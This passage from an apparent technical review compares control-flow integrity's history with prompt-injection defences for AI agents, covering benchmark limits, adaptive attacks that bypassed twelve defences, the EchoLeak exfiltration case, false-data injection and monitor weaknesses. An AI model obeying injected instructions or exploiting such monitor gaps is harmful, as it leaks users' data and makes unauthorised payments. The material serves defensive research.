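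Other estimates vary just as widely. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study of 3,984 skills in which 13.4% had a critical flaw, and warns that high rates could reflect many malicious skills or many false alarms. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, cites a report that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills examined in the first few weeks were malicious. These studies count the skills on offer, not how many people installed them. Even so, 5% would be a high rate for software that, according to Unit 42, gets complete control over the agent's identity once a user installs it.

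### Will cost loosen the rules?

Designers loosened CFI partly because precise checks slowed programs down. Strict rules for agents have a more visible drawback, because they keep the agent from completing some of its tasks.

Foerster and colleagues report that their plan-constrained screen agent keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. The agent reached 57% by completing 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts each. The 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction. On a single attempt, the restricted agent completed only 31, or 28%. Choosing the best of five attempts requires a way to recognise success, and a failed attempt on a real computer may already have changed something.

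The comparison also favors the restricted agent because the researchers limited the unrestricted model to 15 steps per task to save time and money, and it scored 37.7% instead of its published 58.1%. But the quality of the planner mattered more than the model that operated the screen, so newer planners may lose less performance under the restrictions. The restricted agent processed 1.88 times as much text as the unrestricted one. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, processed 29.6 times as much.

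Kolluri and colleagues think that counting completed tasks alone is unfair to strict policies. Researchers usually make the protected agent work without help, but an unprotected agent is safe only if somebody approves its important actions. They therefore counted how many approvals each kind of agent would need on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

| When the agent asks the user | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
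|---|---|---|
| Before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Only when a label check fails, with untrusted data hidden from the planner (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| As with FIDES, but the planner knows the policy and tries to avoid violations (PRUDENTIA) | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, stricter tracking saves the user work. CFI had no such advantage, because programs ran faster without it. The counts are based on the assumption that people approve every legitimate action and reject every attack. Real users who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Fewer prompts may therefore also make approvals more reliable.

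One way to reduce the number of prompts is to make each approval broader. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a whole document, so if an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the email also contains a hidden instruction, the endorsement makes that instruction trusted too, and the label checks will no longer catch its effects. Dongol's results support approving exact calls, which would bring back the ten prompts. Designers who want to spare users from prompts could therefore loosen agent policies, much as designers who wanted speed loosened CFI.

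Third-party tools also create pressure to loosen the rules. Qu and colleagues point out that someone has to write a data policy by hand for each new tool, which is impractical in a marketplace with thousands of them. CFI's designers faced similar pressure from commercial software that came without source code.

The products companies have released rely heavily on the user's judgement. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Computer Use all ask for confirmation before important actions. Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, can read without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and developed FIDES, yet they describe Copilot as relying on confirmations.

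Skills came with much broader permissions. Liu and colleagues explain that once a user approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and connect to the network without further approval. Anthropic published its format for skills as an open standard in October 2025, and coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support similar packages. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to inspect any others thoroughly.

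Some developers are now narrowing the broad permissions that skills began with, whereas CFI's later designers loosened its fairly precise original policy. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that ClawHub started scanning skills for known malware and injected instructions after publication. Shah and Kathrotia, who reported their attacks on combined tools in July 2026, say that ClawHub then added checks for harmful combinations and that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, adopted temporary permissions for one tool at a time. Anthropic set up a working group on requiring each tool to declare what it needs to access.

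## Do current tests show how secure agent guardrails are?

SPA's 0.4% attack success rate and the finding that no injection succeeded against FIDES both come from the AgentDojo benchmark. How well these results measure security depends on how the benchmark works and which attacks it includes.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office, a team chat on Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. In each case, the attacker's text is placed where the agent is likely to read it, such as in an email or a web page. Ordinary code then checks what happened, for example whether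 money moved, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model used as the judge.

AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

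An agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%, so the ASR means little without a utility score beside it.

### What a low success rate leaves open

The ASR is an average, like AIR, the score that made coarse-grained CFI look strong. If there are *N* cases, and *sⱼ* is 1 when the attacker succeeds in case *j* and 0 otherwise, then

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *sⱼ*.

AgentDojo counts every case equally, although a real attacker would pick the easy ones. In its original tests of GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, while one of the attacker's travel goals was never reached. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of cases. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, reports that version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo has 949 cases. The 320 extra cases are all in the office setting, which reduces Slack's share from 17% to 11%. An agent that was vulnerable only on Slack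 would score better on the new version without being any safer.

A benchmark's easy cases can make a defence look stronger than it is, as results for a simple tool filter show. When the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 7.5%. But the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. In the rest, removing the other tools makes the attack impossible. If all the remaining successes fell within that 17%, attacks still succeeded in about 44% of the cases where the filter offers no protection. Crude CFI policies similarly scored a high average indirect target reduction (AIR) by excluding targets that no legitimate jump would use.

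A low attack success rate may also reflect the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model will appear to work.

Even the ranking of models can depend on where the attacker's text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text either in a tool's output or in its description. Of the 78 pairs among 13 models, 35 changed order between the two placements. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Most models changed much less, but a buyer who relied on only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

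An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports an attack success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, but 30% when the attacker has four independent attempts. (Four attempts at exactly 5% could give at most 20%, so the two figures probably count attempts differently.) An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

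None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, but a sample of that size can rule out only success rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source, and attackers can use others. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that defences that stopped nearly all injected instructions let through up to 50% of attacks that used false data.

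### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Unlike AIR, ASR counts attempted attacks, which is an important advantage. This makes it closer to the Basic Exploitation Test, in which an evaluator attacks the protected program. But a fixed attack was written before the defence existed, like the exploits that Abadi and colleagues examined in 2005.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A near-zero rate against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. None of the twelve defences holds an agent to a plan, so the result does not show that plan-constrained designs would fail as badly.

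Ma and colleagues tested some designs that do restrict the agent's actions. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether each attempt worked, so a better-informed attacker should do at least as well. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the results included:

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A trained detector filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
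| DataFilter | A model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | A trained detector filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence, with a model judging departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DRIFT was the most resistant of these four, and its weak point appears to be the part that relies on a model's judgement. Rephrasing an injection does not help against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because CaMeL tracks where data came from instead of looking for suspicious wording. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed the most on four of the five models.

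With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, but in 87.5% when the user let outside content determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Benchmarks with few such requests make agents look safer than they are. They can also hide how much less useful an agent becomes when a defence works by ignoring outside content. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that depend on such content, none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

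Adaptive testing still can't establish that a defence is secure. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break the defence and fail. How much that failure means depends on the attacker's skill, budget and goal. For a plan-constrained agent, the goal matters most. An attacker who only tries to add a forbidden call may fail every time and never discover that supplying a false account number would have worked.

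### Switching off one part at a time

A low ASR does not show which part of a defence is responsible. Researchers can test this by disabling or weakening one part at a time, as Zingrillo and colleagues did with COBRA. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that reruns the agent on weakened versions of untrusted text and blocks any tool call that does not recur. When the researchers weakened the text less, the ASR rose from 0% to 12.17%, but the agent completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that the degree of weakening affects both security and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

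Such tests are harder to interpret when a defence has several stages. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied their own gateway, which checks prompts before they reach an agent's tools. Its early stages settle the clear cases, a small model judges the borderline ones, and the gateway blocks anything left unresolved. In a test of 25,000 prompts, switching off the small model changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the prompts the model would have judged.

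The researchers then left the model in place but held its answer constant. This showed that its answers could change at most 152 decisions, because the gateway's other rules settled the rest. Replacing the model with a much stronger one made almost no difference. The researchers also reviewed 19 layered defences. The parts of 16 had been measured by removing or isolating them, but no one had tried holding a part's answer constant.

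The choice of attacks affects the result just as much. SPA's label checks added little on AgentDojo, where they stopped only four attacks that planning had missed. But correct labels were essential when Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL against false data. Those attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time with no data policies and 0% in strict mode, although strict mode completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's normal mode barely helped, with attacks succeeding 23.1% of the time, and the researchers traced this to a programming error that dropped labels.

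*NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated control rooms, lets researchers switch ten guardrail layers on or off and choose whether the attacker sees redacted summaries or the full state of the system.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. Dongol's fence theorem, for instance, holds whatever the injected text says. But the assumptions about the attacker can decide the verdict. Dongol analysed 25 small example agents, and several are secure against one attacker and insecure against another:

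| Situation | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Labels block every message that contains private data | The attacker cannot see blocked messages | The attacker can see what the agent tried to send |
| An injection tries a tool that the user's private settings may forbid | Refusals are invisible | An error message names the refused tool |
| An injected program overwrites a value that the plan later sends | The runtime discards the program's changes | The changes persist |
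| An injected program reads a web page chosen according to a secret | The attacker cannot see which pages the agent reads | The attacker runs the website |
| The runtime marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it | The model always respects the marks | The model may ignore them |

The proof in the last row is valid, but no proof of this kind can establish that a real model respects the marks, so the assumptions need testing too.

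A proof also answers only the question it poses. The fence theorem concerns leaks, so Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, adds a property for harmful actions, called relative integrity. It uses the same reference agent, whose model never obeys untrusted text. For a run τ, let *T*(τ) be the trusted inputs the agent receives, and let *TE*(τ) be those inputs together with the agent's actions, in order. Relative integrity requires the following:

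If two runs of the real agent have the same *T* but different *TE*, then for each run's *TE*, the reference agent also has a run with that *TE*.

Each reference run must start from a matching state, but it may read different untrusted text. When an outsider changes what the agent does, the reference agent must be capable of the same behaviour. The order of events matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it.

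Dongol applies relative integrity to an agent that pays an invoice. If hidden text makes the agent pay twice or delete the email, the agent fails, because no invoice could make the reference agent do either. If the text changes the payee to the attacker, the agent passes, because the attacker could have got the same payment from the reference agent by putting their own name in the payee field. A machine-checked proof of relative integrity would therefore not rule out the payment to the attacker.

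Neither property implies the other. An assistant that answers every email with the user's calendar might obey an instruction to answer twice. The second answer reveals nothing new, but the reference agent would not send it, so the assistant fails only the integrity test. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant put private data in the web address of an image. Dongol's model of the attack passes the integrity test, because the assistant's answers can include such images anyway, but it fails the test for leaks. An agent can also pass both tests and still be vulnerable, if the reference agent can match the leak in one run and the actions in another but never both in the same run. Dongol defines a third property, relative robustness, to catch this.

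Other researchers prove properties of the rules themselves. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write agent policies in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, so they can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Such a proof does not establish whether the user's task calls for that rule. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that every state an agent reaches satisfies a set of safety rules. The proof assumes that the monitor controls every action and that the formal version of a request captures what the user meant.

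### The case for benchmarks

A test of the actual software revealed the programming error in CaMeL, which a proof about a simplified agent would have missed. A single successful attack shows that a defence has a hole, and a fixed set of attacks can find many holes with little effort. A high attack success rate (ASR) is therefore much more informative than a low one.

Benchmarks also measure how a defence affects the agent's ability to complete its tasks, which Dongol's definitions leave out. In AgentDojo's first tests, a detector for injected text lowered the ASR but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

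Researchers need shared tasks and checks to compare defences. Ma and colleagues relied on them to put ten defences through the same tests on the same models. Debenedetti and colleagues called fixed sets of attacks "unsatisfactory" and designed the AgentDojo benchmark so that others could add new ones. Ma's team and Choi's team have both done so.

Proofs can supply some of those additions. When Dongol shows that an agent leaks a secret, the proof includes two values of the secret, one attacker-written text, and an observation that distinguishes the two values. A developer can test the real system with exactly that case.

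## Which parts of the history do not carry over?

CFI's designers had to put their checks inside the program under attack and ensure that each check added almost no overhead. Agent designers can avoid both limits. But CFI's designers also had source code that defined what the program should do, and agent designers have no equivalent.

### Where the monitor runs

CFI's checks are part of the program they protect, and they share that program's memory with the attacker. Conti and colleagues defeated LLVM's checks by changing a register value that the compiled code had briefly saved to the stack.

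An agent's monitor can run as a separate program, even on a separate machine. An attacker who has taken over the model controls only the text it produces, which the monitor receives as a request for a tool call. In Dongol's formal model, the monitor decides whether to allow a read before receiving the content, so nothing in an email can influence the decision to read it. AgentDojo's test software already checks and executes every call itself.

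This is probably the defender's biggest advantage over the designers of CFI, but a careless design can lose it. If a coding agent can run any command on the computer that hosts its monitor, it may be able to edit the monitor's rules. If the monitor uses a language model to judge calls, the attacker's text may influence that model too. A separate monitor can also contain programming errors, like the one that made CaMeL drop labels.

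### Tens of tools, thousands of fragments

Under a coarse-grained policy, an attacker could still use 1,462 gadgets in a program of about 30 lines. Shah and Kathrotia gave their agents 32 tools. That makes 992 ordered pairs of different tools, few enough for a patient reviewer to look at them all, compared with more than two million pairs of gadgets.

Tools are also easier to remove than gadgets. Taking functions out of the C library did not get rid of gadgets, because many were accidents of how the processor reads bytes. If a developer removes an agent's email tool, and no other tool can send email, the agent can't send any.

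An agent has fewer tools than a program has gadgets, which helps the defender, but by less than the count suggests. A tool that can send any message to anyone is far more powerful than a gadget that adds two numbers, and a single tool that runs any command can do as much as a whole chain of gadgets. Counting tools is therefore misleading in the same way as average indirect target reduction (AIR), which gave every destination equal weight. The advantage is real only when tools are narrow and a rule can check their arguments.

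### A graph and a guess

A program's control-flow graph may be imprecise, but it approximates behavior that the source code defines. An agent's planner, however, works only from the user's request, and no software can check the plan against what the user meant.

Dongol's proofs depend on this guess. If the planner mistakenly sends the user's calendar to the wrong person, the reference agent follows the same plan and sends it there too, so the proof still holds.

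Plans are less reliable than control-flow graphs, which favours the attacker, but they can be much narrower. A program's graph has to allow everything any user might legitimately do, which is why CFI gave the file-sharing program smbclient almost no protection. An agent's plan only has to allow what one request needs. For example, a plan to list the files in a folder can forbid deleting them, even though the same agent may delete files for another request.

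### Exact instructions and loose text

A CFI check compares numbers to see whether a destination has the right label, but text has no such label. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

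The attacker benefits wherever a defence has to interpret text, but much less when a monitor only compares an account number with a list.

The lack of fixed meanings also causes attackers some trouble. A model may not follow an instruction that it followed a minute earlier, whereas a processor always carries out a given instruction in the same way. Attackers can compensate by rewording the injection and trying again, often using another model to reword it.

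### Time for a check

Programs make computed transfers so often that CFI's designers tried to eliminate even single comparisons, and some merged labels to do so. An agent's step, by contrast, usually takes seconds, because a model has to process its context and generate a reply. If a step takes two seconds, a 50-millisecond check makes it 2.5% longer.

A monitor therefore has time to examine every argument, follow labels through a long conversation and look up a supplier's record. This favours the defender and removes one of the reasons for loosening CFI. Blocked tasks and repeated approval prompts still create pressure to loosen the guardrails, and a faster check would not reduce it.

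### What followed the bypasses

After the attacks of 2014 and 2015, compiler and processor makers still adopted CFI as one layer of protection among several, while other engineers worked on eliminating the memory bugs themselves.

Intel first released its 2016 design in the Tiger Lake generation of processors. Alongside the shadow stack, the design includes indirect branch tracking, in which the compiler puts a special instruction at each permitted destination. If a computed call or jump lands anywhere else, the processor raises an error. Arm has a similar feature that can distinguish call destinations from jump destinations, and the open processor standard RISC-V now includes one too. These checks on calls and jumps are still coarse-grained, because the processor accepts any destination with the right kind of marker.

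*On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Classen and Hollick, 2024) explains that developers can add software CFI by changing compiler settings, which takes less work than rewriting a program in a safer language. The paper examines the versions of CFI that reach users, which earlier research had mostly neglected. On Android, it found a gap in the protection of calls between libraries. When a protected library calls a function in another library, LLVM's check relies on code in the destination library. If developers built that library without CFI, the code is missing, and an attacker may be able to reach gadgets there.

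*A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) tested LLVM's control-flow integrity (CFI) checks on calls and jumps against four vulnerabilities, each from a different important category that attackers were known to exploit. CFI blocked exploitation of two of the four. Four selected cases can't establish a success rate, but the result fits the earlier research, in which CFI stopped some serious attacks but not others.

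Memory-safe languages are designed to prevent the memory errors that let attackers hijack a program's control flow. In Go, a program that tries to write past the end of a 64-byte buffer stops with an error. Rust's compiler also tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Both languages let programmers bypass these protections in specially marked code.

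The results on Android are impressive:

- Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, as Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports. Williams-King and colleagues give a figure of about 70% for software in general.
- Google (2025) found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for a given amount of code in Rust than in Android's C and C++.

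The last comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the Rust and C++ code do different jobs and differ in age. The fall in the number of vulnerabilities is stronger evidence. Rust also did not slow Google's developers down. They withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, tested whether combinations of existing tools could make C as safe as Rust. The best combinations covered five of six categories of memory error. Those five accounted for 99.8% of the recorded vulnerabilities they considered, so the missing category may matter little in practice. But Rust was faster than the protected C programs on seven of nine tests, and the slowdowns relative to Rust ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 times. Adding layers can also create new problems, even when each layer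 works well alone. One pair of tools crashed immediately when used together because they handled memory in conflicting ways.

CHERI, a hardware technology developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, lets developers keep existing C and C++ code. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which contain an address, the bounds of the memory they can access, and a list of permitted uses. The processor keeps a hidden mark that shows whether a capability is valid, and clears the mark if a program tampers with the capability. If an attacker overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor will not use the result as a pointer.

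When Cambridge researchers moved about six million lines of C and C++ to CHERI, they had to change only about 1,600 lines (0.026%). The larger obstacle was commercial. By 2020, software companies did not want to adapt their programs without hardware to run them on, and chip makers did not want to build that hardware without customers. A British programme with £70 million from the government and £100 million from industry paid for Morello, a research prototype from Arm. Companies have since announced CHERI designs for embedded devices and larger processors.

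Neither repair guarantees that a program will do what its owner wants. The Nimda worm corrupted no memory, so a web server written in Rust could have had the flaw it exploited.

### Can models separate instructions from data?

The equivalent repair for agents would be a model that can read untrusted content without that content changing the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this goal and warns that the special characters or labels developers often use to mark such content do not create a hard boundary.

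David C doubts that such a repair will ever be complete. SQL injection can be fully repaired because a developer can send a database the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. But a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and it processes instructions and data in the same way. David C therefore recommends limiting what a model can do if a prompt injection succeeds. One rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

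Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that a perfect repair is impossible in current models. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request and in an attacker's email, so the model has to infer from context who wrote it. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's internal representations of trusted text, and *Q* the distribution for untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

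½ × (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.9, even the best possible test is wrong 5% of the time.

Pant and colleagues then consider decisions, such as whether to call a tool, that should depend on what an untrusted text means and not on how it is spelled or whether it contains meaningless characters. There are unlimited ways to write the same thing, and training can cover only some of them, so they conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee the right decision every time.

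The argument shows that training on examples cannot provide a guarantee. It doesn't show that every trained model must fail, because a model may still behave correctly on wordings it has never encountered. In the researchers' own small test, two models refused all five injected requests, although the injections changed the length and tone of some replies. The theorem does not cover a monitor outside the model, or a model whose design permanently separates the two kinds of text. Pant and colleagues list such a design as the counterpart of non-executable memory, and they list the counterpart of memory-safe languages as an open problem.

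#### Giving data a different embedding

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built a model that marks data permanently by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The word "send" in an email therefore has a different embedding from "send" in a request. The software around the model decides which text to rotate, and an attacker cannot forge the mark by typing special characters.

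Compared with ordinary models given the same training, ASIDE raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. It also reduced the rate of successful injections from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. The model followed injected text almost twice as often when that text had the embeddings of instructions instead of data, so rotating the data embeddings did make a difference.

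A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in the ASIDE model's first layers, but some attacks still worked. A model can therefore contain a reliable record of which text is data and still follow an instruction in that text. Non-executable memory is a stronger protection because the processor will not run anything marked non-executable.

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges, using models with at most 13 billion parameters. A later team, which included three of the ASIDE researchers, applied the method to a larger model and tested it as an agent. The model completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo because it often failed to produce usable tool calls.

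#### Limiting what the model attends to

Those later tests come from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which takes a different approach by adding a learned gate to each of a language model's many attention heads. Each head determines how much one token draws on the others, and the gate can reduce the attention that the head gives to untrusted text. If a head would have divided its attention equally between a request and an email, a gate of 0.1 on the email changes the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend fully to the email, so the model can summarise it.

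For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 new ones. The researchers compared it with SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections. They used an attacking model that learns from its failures but cannot inspect its target. The highest attack success rates were:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
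| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B even without a defence, which again shows how little we can learn from such a test.

The gates also harmed the model's other abilities less than SecAlign did. On one set of exam questions, Llama scored 56% without a defence, 55% with the gates and 16% with SecAlign.

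But the gates never close completely, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can still succeed. The defense does usefully delay such an attacker, who needed roughly three times the computation required against the undefended model to reach a 50% success rate.

#### Training against stronger attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, improved the training instead. SecAlign teaches a model to prefer safe answers while keeping it close to the original model, so that it does not lose other abilities. The trouble is that the original model often obeys injections, and staying close to it preserves some of that behaviour. SecPO uses a better target. Let *x* be an ordinary input, *x′* the same input with an injection added, and π₀ the original model. The ideal model π* would satisfy

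π*(*y* | *x′*) = π₀(*y* | *x*)

for every possible answer *y*. In other words, it would answer as the original model would have done without the injection. This is close to judgement integrity, but only for injected instructions. No such model exists, but the researchers can calculate its answers during training because they added the injections themselves and still have the clean inputs.

The model was also trained on much stronger attacks, found by searching through up to 240 attempts for each example. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task, attacks succeeded against the new model 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, the best-defended earlier model. The highest success rates across three kinds of adaptive attack were 13.3% for the new model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability.

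This is a large improvement, but it covers a narrower problem than agents face. Chen, Peng and colleagues assume that the software marks untrusted text for the model, and that the model should never follow instructions in that text. They exclude tasks such as "do everything on this online to-do list", which require following outside instructions. Their main tests also exclude attackers who can inspect the model's internals.

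Labels can even have the opposite of their intended effect. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) examines presenting untrusted text as a tool result, since developers train models to give tool results little authority. In some cases the models gave them more authority instead. The paper suggests that this may be because tool results are usually correct in training, so models learn to trust them.

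Agents therefore have no equivalent of Rust or CHERI yet. The new methods make attacks fail more often but do not rule them out. They could still help inside a plan-constrained agent, especially in the quarantined model. If an email contains a hidden instruction to report a different account number, a better-trained model may ignore it. But separating instructions from data will not help if the invoice openly gives the attacker's number.

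### Speculative execution as a rival comparison

Dongol's idea of relative security comes from research on speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what the program will do next and runs those instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces that affect how quickly later instructions run. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks used such traces to learn secrets.

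| Processor | Agent |
|---|---|
| Runs ahead on predictions | Has a model that may obey injected text |
| Runs every instruction in order | Has a model that never obeys untrusted text (the reference agent) |
| Leaks something only when it runs ahead | Leaks something only when the model obeys an injection |
| Has a barrier that stops it from running ahead | Has a fence that takes tools away |

In one respect, Spectre is a better comparison for agents than CFI is. The hijacks CFI was designed to stop start with a programmer's mistake, such as a missing length check, while Spectre and prompt injection both exploit a component that is working much as its designers intended. The Spectre comparison also covers leaks through steps that a control-flow graph would allow, because it focuses on what an attacker can learn. CFI remains the closer comparison for harmful actions that reveal nothing, such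 as an extra payment.

Dongol could reuse definitions and machine-checked theorems from research on processors, but the standard proof method did not work for every agent. Dongol proved that it cannot handle the assistant that may send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection makes the real agent send the calendar immediately after reading the email, while the reference agent sends it a few steps later. The standard method has to move the two reference runs forward together, but when the real agent's messages first reveal a difference between two calendars, the reference agent has not sent anything yet. Dongol therefore developed another method that matches each real run with a reference run separately.

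Dongol points out that the comparison between processors and agents does not hold for where to put the barrier. A processor's barrier can go just before the instruction that leaks the secret, but an agent's barrier has to be in place before the agent reads anything untrusted.

A processor discards a wrong prediction once it detects the mistake, but an injected instruction can remain in a model's context indefinitely. A restriction on the agent's tools therefore has to stay in place for as long as the instruction does. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent handles emails in a loop and regains its sending tool for each new email. An instruction in an earlier email can then make the agent leak the user's data with the restored tool. In a similar loop, the agent starts a fresh session for each email, which prevents the leak by clearing the old text from the model's context before the tool is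 restored.
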